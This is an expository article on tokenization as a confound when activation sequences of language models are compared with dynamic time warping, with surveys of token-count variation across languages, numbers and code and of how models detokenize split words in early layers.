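# Token-count differences as a confound when comparing neural network activations across speeds

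## What is a warping-invariant comparison of activations?

A language model turns a text into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) called activations. Much of the research into how these models work compares one such sequence with another. A comparison is warping-invariant if pace does not affect the result, so two sequences match when they pass through similar states in the same order, even if one stays in a state for five steps and the other for two. Speech engineers developed the standard method in the 1970s to recognise spoken words by matching them against stored templates, as *Acoustic absement in detail* (2023) recounts.

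Software typically cuts a speech recording into frames at a fixed interval, often ten milliseconds, so a word that fills twice as many frames lasted about twice as long. A recording of a language model's activations has one step per token, and tokens don't correspond to a fixed amount of time, text or meaning, so the number of steps doesn't measure length in the same way.

### Tokens and activation sequences

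A token is the unit of text that a language model reads. It can be a whole word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model receives it. *LLBPE* (2026) describes byte-pair encoding (BPE) as the dominant tokenization method in large language models. BPE began as a way to compress files, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*.

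BPE builds its vocabulary by starting from single characters, counting every adjacent pair in a body of text, merging the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeating. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) works through the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. Replacing dc with e then gives ede, which reduces the original eight symbols to three. After enough merges over enough text, most common words are single tokens and rarer ones stay in pieces. In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, a tokenizer that has learned its merges from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

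The tokenizer is deterministic, so it gives any string exactly one split, the canonical tokenization, even though other token sequences can spell the same string. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists some of these alternatives for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For example, "the" is one token, but "t" plus "he" and "th" plus "e" also spell it. The canonical split need not be the shortest. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thinging" into three tokens, "T", "hing" and "ing", although two, "Th" and "inging", would be enough. So the number of tokens in a word depends largely on which strings were frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer, and only loosely on the word's length or difficulty.

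Inside the model, each token first becomes a vector, and the whole row of vectors then goes through a stack of layers. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) writes the step from one layer to the next as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1))

where h is a table with one row per token and F is the update that layer ℓ computes. Each layer adds to what is already there, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The update has two parts, which *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) distinguishes by their reach: attention combines information from several positions, and the feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Neither part inserts or deletes a row. A prompt of n tokens therefore gives n vectors at every layer, however many words it has.

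An activation sequence is the series of vectors recorded at one layer, one per token, and the token axis is their ordering by token position. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, each vector has 1,536 numbers, so a ten-token prompt gives ten such vectors at each layer. If one word in the prompt were split into three tokens, three of the ten vectors would correspond to that word.

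### Which speed?

The speed of a model's computation can mean at least three things. One is wall-clock time, the number of seconds the hardware takes. This has little to do with the order of the text, because each layer processes all of a prompt's tokens in parallel.

Depth can also serve as the time axis. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) treats successive layers as time steps of the residual stream, and *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) likewise follows a single token from its first vector to its last. On this axis, a fast computation would settle within a few layers. Splitting a word into several tokens does not lengthen the axis, because each token goes through the same number of layers as an unsplit word.

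The third is token position, measured by how many tokens pass while the model's state at a fixed layer moves from one stage to the next. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call a path along the tokens horizontal and a path up the layers vertical. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction, with one measure for the change between adjacent generation steps and another for the change between adjacent layers. Tempo, the number of steps that one occurrence of a pattern takes relative to another, is defined only for a specified axis, and token counts distort it on the horizontal one.

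### Looking for what recurs

Motif discovery finds patterns that approximately repeat in a long sequence, without being given the pattern beforehand. A motif is a stretch that recurs, within a set tolerance, elsewhere in the same sequence or in another. *Matrix Profile XXII* (Alaee, Kamgar and Keogh, 2020) defines the motif more narrowly, as the pair of stretches of a chosen length L with the smallest distance between them. It excludes overlapping pairs, which it calls trivial matches, because a stretch nearly always resembles the one that starts a step later. *LoCoMotif* (Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues, 2023) looks for whole sets of occurrences, which may differ in length.

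Whether a comparison is warping-invariant depends on the distance it uses. The usual choice, Euclidean distance, compares the first step of one stretch with the first step of the other, the second with the second, and so on, so it can miss matches whose timing differs. Alaee and colleagues found an example in a month of household electricity readings. The data held two runs of the same dishwasher programme, with the same stages of pumping and spraying slightly out of step. Only a distance that allowed for these timing differences ranked the two runs as the closest pair. Euclidean distance picked a different pair, which also looked like a reasonable match.

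The hope for language models is similar. Suppose a model uses one procedure whenever it links a verb to a distant subject. The stages would come in the same order in every prompt, but one prompt might have two words between subject and verb and another might have nine. A rigid comparison would miss the recurrence. *Neural Approaches to Spoken Content Embedding* (Settle, 2023) lists tempo among the "nuisance variations" of speech, together with dialect, gender and noise. Tempo is a nuisance in the same sense for a researcher looking for a repeated computation, though after finding a match, the researcher may well want to know which occurrence took longer. The standard alignment method provides both the match and the difference in tempo.

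### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns two ordered sequences at the least total cost, and lets one step of either match several steps of the other. Let the sequences be x, with N steps, and y, with M steps. The algorithm first fills a table C, where C(i,j) is the distance between step i of x and step j of y. It then fills a second table R with accumulated costs. *DWA-KD* (2026), a method for training one language model from another that has a different tokenizer, gives the rule in its usual form:

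R(i,j) = C(i,j) + min( R(i−1,j), R(i,j−1), R(i−1,j−1) )

Each cell's value is its own cost plus the smallest of the three terms in the bracket. These terms correspond to the permitted moves (advance in x alone, in y alone, or in both). None of the moves goes backwards, so the alignment preserves order, which is the monotonicity rule. The endpoint rule requires the first steps to match each other and the last steps to match each other. Settle's version of the algorithm enforces this by setting R(0,0) to zero and every other border cell to infinity, then reading the answer from R(N,M). Tracing the minimizing choices back from R(N,M) gives the warping path, the list of matched positions.

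A made-up example with plain numbers instead of vectors shows the mechanism. Let x be 2, 5, 9 and let y be 2, 5, 5, 5, 9, with the absolute difference as the distance. The accumulated costs are:

| R | y₁ = 2 | y₂ = 5 | y₃ = 5 | y₄ = 5 | y₅ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| x₂ = 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| x₃ = 9 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The bottom-right cell is zero, so DTW treats the two sequences as identical. The path (1,1), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (3,5) matches the single 5 in x with all three 5s in y. A step-by-step comparison with the first three values of y would have matched 9 with 5 and given a distance of 4.

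The slope of this path gives the relative speed of the two sequences. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues explain that a diagonal step means time advances equally in both sequences, and any other step means it does not. In the example, y takes three steps over the middle value while x takes one, so an analyst would say that y runs at a third of x's speed there. A single sideways step has no meaningful slope, so the analyst has to estimate speed over several steps.

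DTW was applied to text in 1994, when *Aligning Noisy Parallel Corpora Across Language Groups* used it to pair English words with Chinese ones by the spacing between their occurrences in two versions of a text. The sequences for "governor" and its Chinese counterpart had 212 and 254 steps. If the two texts had been perfectly aligned translations, the DTW path would have been a straight line from corner to corner, with about 1.2 Chinese steps for each English one.

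A motif search usually changes two features of plain DTW. Local versions drop the endpoint rule, because the start of a motif is not known in advance. Warping is also limited, because almost anything will match if one step can stretch over fifty. LoCoMotif allows only moves that keep the slope between ½ and 2.

DTW also differs from rescaling a whole sequence, a distinction that *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) draws explicitly. *Breaking the Loop* (2025), which studies models that get stuck repeating themselves, rescales token positions to fractions of the total length, so that step 500 of 1,000 lines up with step 1,000 of 2,000. This removes a difference in overall length, but it can't correct a stretch in only one place, such as a word split into more tokens.

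### Has anyone run such a search on a language model?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run a motif search based on dynamic time warping (DTW) over language-model activations, though the parts of such a search exist in the literature.

Jaca and colleagues come closest. They changed a prompt's initial vectors very slightly, let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generate text from each version, and measured how far the resulting activation sequences diverged, using DTW as one of several distances. But their comparison window moves along both sequences in step, so it compares each passage only with its counterpart in the other run. A motif search would have to compare passages from different positions.

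They also drew recurrence plots, which mark every pair of steps in one sequence whose vectors are closer than a threshold. A diagonal line in such a plot is a stretch that recurs at the same pace. At the first layer the marks looked almost random. Deeper layers had many short diagonals, and regular stripes where the model was writing enumerated lists. So there seems to be recurring structure for a search to find, at least in the one small model they examined this way. They caution that distances between sequences of single-token vectors were often noisy and tracked differences in meaning poorly, so they turned towards windows and whole-sentence representations.

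*SALA* (2026) uses DTW on a different kind of reasoning sequence. A language model rewrites each problem as a list of reasoning operations, and DTW aligns the embeddings of those operations. Because each step is a whole operation, the alignment doesn't depend on token counts.

### The confound

A confound is a factor that varies with what a researcher wants to measure and affects the data in the same way. Here the researcher wants to measure the pace of a computation from slopes along the token axis, and the confound is the number of tokens in a stretch of text.

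Among the GPT-2 examples that Vieira and colleagues list, "thanks" is canonically one token, but it can also be split non-canonically into "tha", "n", "ks". If the other three words in "thanks for the help" take one token each, the model produces four vectors per layer for the canonical version and six for the other. Suppose the vectors for the three pieces all lie nearer to the vector for "thanks" than to any other. DTW will then match all three pieces to "thanks" and the remaining words one to one. The warping path's slope is 3 over the first word and 1 over the rest, so a researcher who never looked at the tokens could report that the model slowed to a third of its speed on "thanks", even though the text is identical in both versions.

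The model did do more arithmetic in the second case, because it processed three positions for one word, and it may have done something different with the extra positions. The slope would be 3 whether those positions did real additional work or were idle, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

The assumption about nearby vectors can also fail, which causes the opposite error. Jaca and colleagues note that first-layer states are still close to the raw token vectors, and that different tokens there point in nearly perpendicular directions. If so, "tha", "n" and "ks" would all be far from "thanks" at that layer, the alignment distance would be large, and a search with a strict tolerance would reject two copies of the same sentence as unrelated. This is an inference from their observation, since they did not test split words.

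GPT-2's tokenizer would never split "thanks" into "tha", "n", "ks" by itself, so someone has to force this particular pair. In ordinary text, though, two prompts that differ only in a surname, one common and one rare, will often have different token counts without any forcing.

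## When does the same word or number take a different number of tokens?

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?* that a tokenizer splits each word the same way every time, just as it does a whole string. BPE tokens don't usually cross a space, so a word with spaces on both sides keeps the same tokens whatever words surround it. (A few newer tokenizers, such as SuperBPE, do merge across spaces.) If the count for one word differs between two recordings, either the word was written differently or a different tokenizer split it. The rest of the variation comes from comparing different words, numbers or languages that a study treats as equivalent.

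### Spacing, capitals and word form

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "factorial" after a space and "factorial" after a dot are different strings. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) rewrote programs in ways that changed their tokens but not their meaning. In one example, ".factorial" splits into ".factor" and "ial", while ". factorial", with a space after the dot, splits into "." and " factorial". Both versions have two tokens, but the name is spread over both tokens in the first and is whole in the second. A researcher who compared only the totals would miss this difference.

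Changing capitals has a similar effect. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, "triangle_area" takes two tokens and "TRIANGLE_AREA" takes three, because "TRIANGLE" breaks into "TRI" and "ANGLE". The count can also fall, as when "input_clipboard", which takes three tokens, becomes "inputClipboard", which takes two.

Some tokenizers add a space that the user never typed. According to the blog post *I blame the tokenizer*, the one for Llama-2, an older open model from Meta, puts a space in front of every string before splitting it. The added space merges with "hello" into a single token, but a globe emoji becomes two tokens, one for the space and one for the emoji. So a researcher who counts a word's tokens by tokenizing it alone may get a different number than the word takes inside a prompt.

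Spelling errors usually add tokens, since a misspelled word is less likely to match a long string in the vocabulary. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, replaced an increasing number of randomly chosen characters in an essay. The essay stayed the same length, but the average number of characters per token fell exponentially.

Inflection can give one form of a word more tokens than another, as with "low" and "lower" in the toy example. Prefixes and abbreviations also produce mismatches. In the open models Qwen3 and Olmo3, the full names of mm, cm, km, mg and kg take two tokens each, while most other unit names and abbreviations take one, according to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026).

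### Rare words and different tokenizers

Roberts and colleagues measured the number of tokens per word for the 10,000 most frequent English words. With every tokenizer they plotted, this number rose as the words became less common. A popular rule of thumb is that a token equals 0.75 words. The Claude and Gemini tokenizers fit more than 0.75 words into a token for the 5,000 most common words, and only approached that figure near the 10,000th. Words drawn at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database, averaged 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, or between two and three tokens per word.

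The token count of a rare word can also vary a good deal between tokenizers. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in Fuyu, five in DeepSeek V3, six in GPT-5 and nine in the first two generations of Llama. Counts for ordinary sentences vary less. A twelve-word saying about a fox and a hedgehog takes 15 tokens in Llama 3 and 18 in the two earlier generations.

The count can also change between models from the same company. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), the same text takes roughly 30% more tokens in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models than in earlier ones. Repeating a study with identical prompts on the next version of a model may therefore produce a longer token axis.

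### Languages

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is close to the same for English in every recent tokenizer. It varies much more for other languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured it with eleven tokenizers on FLORES, a set of sentences that professional translators have put into many languages. These are some of the results:

| Tokenizer | English | French | Hausa | Yoruba |
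|---|---|---|---|---|
| o200k (OpenAI) | 1.22 | 1.44 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| Llama 4 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 2.55 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.25 | 1.71 | 2.12 | 2.93 |
| BLOOM | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.91 | 1.69 |

All four languages use the Latin alphabet, so script alone can't explain the differences. The ranking also varies by tokenizer, with Yoruba words taking more tokens than Hausa words in four of these tokenizers but fewer in BLOOM.

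Some other languages show larger gaps. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) reports between 2.2 and 3.7 tokens per word for Czech and Polish, depending on the tokenizer, and 7.5 for Hindi in GPT-2. Newer tokenizers have closed much of the Hindi gap. Gemma 3 averages 9.3 bytes of Hindi per token, compared with 1.7 for GPT-2. But some current models still split certain languages into very short tokens. Qwen3, for example, splits Bengali, Tamil and Telugu almost into single characters (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*).

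Fertility is a poor measure for comparing languages, because the amount of content in a word varies between them. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Using more than one token for that word doesn't make a tokenizer wasteful. A better measure is the token premium, which compares the number of tokens needed for the same content in two languages. For Bengali against English, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Earlier surveys, summarised in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), put the range across languages at 2 to 15 times.

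Unequal amounts of training text can't fully explain why some languages take more tokens than others to express the same thing. Tokenizer builders use far more English text than Bengali or Yoruba, but Arnett and colleagues found large differences even when the amounts were equal. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, covering 97 languages, and compared those with the same vocabulary size and 300 megabytes of training text each. One cause of the remaining differences seems to be that the tokenizers couldn't merge across spaces, which affects languages differently because some use many more spaces than others to express the same thing. Allowing these merges reduced the differences, and so did choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language. Training on translations of the same texts, which they tried for seven of the worst-affected languages, made little difference.

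Roberts and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between a language's share of web text and its characters per token. Rarity therefore predicts token count more reliably for words within English than for whole languages.

### Code

Programming languages have few unusual characters and a lot of repeated phrasing, and recent tokenizers handle them about equally well. Gubler found nearly identical numbers of bytes per token for code in Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss, although the three differ widely on human languages. GPT-2, whose builders included little code, lagged by 29% to 51%. In tests by Roberts and colleagues, Python code and English essays both had among the most characters per token.

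Token counts within code vary mostly because of the names programmers invent, and code doesn't necessarily take more tokens than prose of the same length. GPT-4o's tokenizer applies a fixed splitting rule before any merging, and Meister (2026) notes in *TokEval* that this rule cuts names at internal capitals. A name such as "possibleSolutions" therefore can't be a single token, however often it occurs, whereas a short lowercase variable name usually can. As a result, two programs that do the same thing can have quite different token axes if one programmer prefers long names.

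### Numbers

Tokenizers treat numbers by rule more than by frequency, so their token counts are easier to predict. If a token can hold at most c digits, a number with n digits takes

⌈n / c⌉

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) states the rule in this form. Two values of c are common. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models use one token per digit, while gpt-oss and the newer Llama models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. A twelve-digit number takes twelve tokens in the first group and four in the second.

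Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer, but its API returns token counts. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used these counts to work out how two Claude models split numbers, by lengthening a number after the words "I ate". The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on to the fortieth, as it would if the digits were grouped in threes from the left. Forty digits took 14 tokens in Claude and would take 40 in Qwen2.5. In both, the space before a number was a separate token, whereas a space before an ordinary word usually merges with the word.

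When the digits don't divide evenly into threes, the tokenizer has to leave the short group at one end. Left-aligned grouping starts from the first digit and leaves the remainder at the end. Right-aligned grouping starts from the last digit, as people do when they write thousands separators. The number 12345 then comes out as follows:

| Written form | Rule | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12345 | one digit each | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 5 |
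| 12345 | threes, left-aligned | 123 / 45 | 2 |
| 12345 | threes, right-aligned | 12 / 345 | 2 |
| 12,345 | one digit each | 1 / 2 / , / 3 / 4 / 5 | 6 |
| 12,345 | threes, either way | 12 / , / 345 | 3 |
| twelve thousand three hundred and forty-five | ordinary words | one per word, plus the hyphen | 8 |

The last row is an estimate that assumes every word is a single token. If the estimate is right, the same quantity takes up two token positions in one prompt and eight in another.

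Tokenizers usually group digits from the left. *IGC* (2025) confirmed this for Llama 3.1 8B, and Zheng and colleagues give the example of 1000000, which becomes "100", "000" and "0". Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, used commas to force right-aligned groups in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which made the models better at arithmetic.

Alignment matters for comparing activations even though it doesn't change the token count. With left-aligned groups, both 1234 and 12345 take two tokens and begin with "123". That token represents 123 tens in the first number and 123 hundreds in the second. A researcher who checked that the two prompts had equal token counts would still be comparing positions with different place values.

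Decimals increase the difference in token count between the two schemes. Qwen3 mostly splits them into single characters, and Olmo3 mostly splits them into groups of three digits with the point as a separate token, so 1234.567 should take eight tokens in Qwen3 and four in Olmo3.

### Why the variation doesn't average out

Token counts vary with how common a word is, its language and the topic of the text, which are often the things researchers want to compare. Running more prompts would average out random differences in token count, but not these systematic ones.

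Tokenizers cut some place names more finely than others. Roberts and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the latitude and longitude of about 48,000 towns and cities, and its errors were larger for names with fewer characters per token. They hypothesize that places rarely mentioned in the training text are both harder to locate and less likely to have long tokens of their own. This could confound a study that compares activation sequences for prompts about famous and obscure towns to see whether the model takes longer to retrieve an unfamiliar fact. The obscure names will tend to fill more positions for their length, so the prompts containing them will look slower whether or not retrieval is slower.

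Topic has a weaker effect. Essays in the same tests had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers. But *Beyond Fertility* (2025) found that English fertility was very consistent between formal and informal writing, so a change of register alone may have little effect on token counts. It also warns that average fertility doesn't show which words a tokenizer splits. Two prompts with the same fertility can have their extra tokens in different places, and the local slope of a warping path depends on where they are.

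With numbers, the token count can change at the same boundary a study is testing. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether models represent 9 and 10 as further apart than their sizes alone would predict, because 9 has one digit and 10 has two. In six models, the activations fit this pattern better than they fit a smooth scale. In four of the six, though, 10 also takes one more token than 9. The other two, both Llama-3 models, use one token for each number and still showed the effect, so an extra token can't explain it in those models.

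Cacioli also argues, on less convincing evidence, that extra tokens make the effect stronger. The effect was much larger at 100 than at 10, which Cacioli attributes to the extra token that four of the models need at 100. But the largest increase, 12.7 times, was in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which isn't one of those four.

The overlap is harder to remove across languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's activations in its default assistant role from its activations when it plays a character. They did this for 31 languages, and the direction was shorter and less like the English one in languages with little web text. Yoo and colleagues realised that token counts might explain this, because they had averaged activations over tokens, and an average over many word fragments could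 be weaker. They measured tokens per character because some of the languages don't put spaces between words. Tokens per character had a correlation of −0.755 with the direction's length and −0.875 with its similarity to the English direction.

In a regression that included both token count and web share, token count no longer predicted the direction's length (p = 0.544), but it still predicted similarity to English (p = 0.005), as did web share. A researcher who saw only the activations could have attributed the whole difference to the model's persona.

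## How does a language model process a word that is split into several tokens?

How much a split word distorts a comparison depends on what the model stores in the extra vectors. If all three vectors of a three-token word represented the whole word in the same way, a warping-invariant comparison could match them to a single step. If the first two carried no information, a researcher could delete them.

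A language model combines the tokens of a split word into a representation of the whole word, mostly in its early layers. Researchers call this detokenization. The combined representation forms at the position of the word's final token.

### From pieces to a word

The models discussed here are causal, meaning that each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not on later ones. If "advanced" is artificially split into "ad" and "vanced", the vector for "ad" therefore can't depend on "vanced". If "adopted" is split into "ad" and "opted" after the same preceding text, its vector for "ad" will be identical to the one in "advanced" at every layer.

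A model can sometimes guess a word or name before it has read all the tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The", "E" and "iff", after which "Eiffel Tower" is already likely. Guessing early is harder with a token like "ad", which could begin hundreds of words.

When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the vector at the second position starts out representing only "vanced". Attention then adds information from "ad", and the feed-forward part of the layer, usually called the MLP, combines the two. Over the next few layers, the vector comes to represent "advanced".

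For this to work, attention has to find the right earlier token. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how the smallest GPT-2 model does this, mainly by examining its weights. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which separately score the earlier positions to decide how much to take from each. In GPT-2's first layer, the input at position i is a token vector e plus a position vector p, so the score for attending from position i to position j expands into six terms:

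s(i,j) = (eᵢWeⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWeⱼᵀ + eᵢWpⱼᵀ) / σᵢσⱼ + (beⱼᵀ + bpⱼᵀ) / σⱼ

Here W and b come from the head's learned weights, and σ is a scaling factor from the normalisation step. Apart from the scaling, the first term depends on the two tokens but not on their positions, so Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

When all 50,257 possible partners for the token "iens" were compared, two of the twelve heads gave the highest score to " sap", which makes " sapiens". One of them, head 7, gave its second-highest score to "Al", which makes "Aliens". The same head also linked " Jackson" to " Peter" and " Michael", so it joins the parts of names as well as the parts of words. Its scores separated token pairs that are common in web text from other pairs well, with an average AUROC of 0.88 (0.5 is chance). The terms that depend on position add a preference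 for nearby tokens.

These weights explain how "iens" could find "sap", but Kamoda and colleagues could not say how the model turns the mechanism off when a word is already a single token and has no pieces to collect.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) measured attention in Llama 2-7B on 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles. In the first two or three layers, the word's second token attended to its first much more strongly than a single-token word attended to the token before it. In later layers, this attention fell by up to 90%, to below the level for single-token words. So the model seems to gather information from a word's earlier tokens in the first few layers and make little use of those tokens afterwards.

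### Comparing split words with whole ones

Attention weights show which positions a head draws on, but not whether the information it takes from them affects the resulting word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested this by changing the model's internal vectors directly. They collected 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2-7B and ran each word both whole and artificially split. The whole version served as a reference for what the split version should produce.

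Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between two vectors at layer 30 of the model's 32 layers. One is the vector for the whole word, and the other is the vector at the last-subword position of the split word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. (Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second layer.)

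When a split has higher canonicity, the model's most likely next token is also more often the same as for the whole word. The two matched 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and 24% of the time among the lowest fifth.

Two splits of "advanced" show how much the outcome can vary when the token count is the same. After "ad" plus "vanced", the model's predictions nearly match those for the whole word, with continuations such as "technology". After "advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter give canonicity scores for the best and worst two-token splits of several other words:

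| Word | Best split | Canonicity | Worst split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 |
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 |

The words in the table come from those with the largest gaps, so most words will vary less. Still, the examples rule out a simple correction for token count, because every split in the table adds exactly one step to the token axis, but only some end near the vector for the intended word. Keeping the stem whole doesn't guarantee that they will, since "show" plus "n" and "advance" plus "d" both fail.

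### What attention and the MLP each contribute

To find out which parts of the model reconstruct a word from its tokens, Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split with a failed one that shared a token. In one set of 6,409 pairs, the splits shared the last token. For example, "po" plus "or" reconstructs "poor" well (0.91), while "err" plus "or" reconstructs "error" badly (0.48). In a second set of 6,254 pairs, they shared the first token, as in "fo" plus "lder" (0.94) and "fo" plus "od" (0.51).

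They then used activation patching, which means copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another and letting the second run finish. If they copy a vector from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and the "error" run ends up closer to "poor", the copied vector must have carried information about "poor". They scored each patch by how much of the gap it closed:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

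Each quantity on the right is a similarity to the whole-word vector of the successful word. A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means it fully reproduced the successful word.

When the last token is the same, the last-subword position starts from the same vector in both runs, so any later difference must come from the first token through attention. Copying the output of layer 1's attention at this position raised similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful run. This closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer. Copying the same component from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

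When the first token is the same, attention brings forward nearly the same information in both runs, and copying attention's output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the final token.

Attention also moves information between ordinary neighbouring words, so the first result might not have been specific to split words. To check this, Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

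Three attention heads accounted for most of the effect, but the vectors they wrote pointed only very slightly towards the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Most of the word's representation is built afterwards. Deleting the layer 1 MLP's output at the last position reduced canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, while deleting the output of any MLP beyond layer 3 had almost no effect.

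### Does the model look the word up?

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the MLPs are essential, but they interpret the MLPs' role differently. They propose that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, and that the MLPs retrieve the matching entry after attention has combined information from the word's tokens.

One test split words such as "eating" into a stem and a suffix, and removed the MLP updates that matched the full word. These updates came from only about 5% of layers, but removing them reduced the share of words that could be decoded from the suffix position from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates made little difference.

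Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the layer 1 MLP's output up from zero, and canonicity rose smoothly to its normal level. They argue from this that the MLP isn't looking up a stored entry, because they would have expected a lookup to produce a threshold or a step.

I don't think this settles the disagreement, and the two accounts may be closer than they appear. Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word and some words stored in more than one layer. Such a lexicon could also respond smoothly. Their evidence comes largely from later layers than the one Busigin and Pinter scaled. Both studies find that the word-level vector forms at the last-subword position, which matters more for comparing activations than the disagreement does.

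### How many layers it takes

Words split into more tokens take more layers to process, but the increase slows down. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire vector at the last-subword position, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer by which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2-7B, this was layer 2 for two-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. Going from two tokens to three added about three layers, and each further token added less than one.

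The differing token's distance from the end of the word matters, as well as the word's length. In three-token words that differed only in the middle token, the model reached 80% by layer 3, compared with layer 5 when the first token differed.

The same division of labour between attention and the MLP appeared in all twelve models they tested, but the depth varied widely. The best predictor was the positional encoding, the method by which a model represents the order of its tokens. Some models learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Rotary encoding (RoPE) and ALiBi instead give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. These are the layers at which six of the models reached 80%:

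| Model | Positional encoding | Total layers | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RoPE | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

GPT-J and GPT-2 XL use the same tokenizer, so it can't explain the difference between them. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with learned positions needs several layers to identify it. They haven't tested this.

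The build-up is slower in GPT-2. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, copying the whole vector after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. The first-layer token affinities that Kamoda and colleagues analyzed are therefore probably just the beginning of the process in those models.

Positional encoding doesn't fully explain which layers recover a split word. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split text into single characters and checked how many of the original tokens they could decode at each layer. At the best layer, they recovered about 96% in Gemma-2-9B, 56% to 71% in Llama-3.2-3B and 51% to 55% in Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma and Llama both use RoPE, but Gemma recovered most of the tokens in early layers, whereas Llama recovered some early and most of the rest in middle to late layers.

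Blocking attention between characters of the same original token in the first five layers reduced recovery, which supports the account based on split words. But Yang and colleagues counted a token as recovered if it appeared at any position in the text, so their main score can't show that words form at the last position.

These differences in depth also complicate comparisons of activations at a single layer. At layer 3 of Llama 2-7B, the last position of a two-token word already contains most of the information needed to represent the word, while the last position of a four-token word does not. A researcher who compared only the last-subword vectors at that layer would therefore still be comparing words at different stages of processing.

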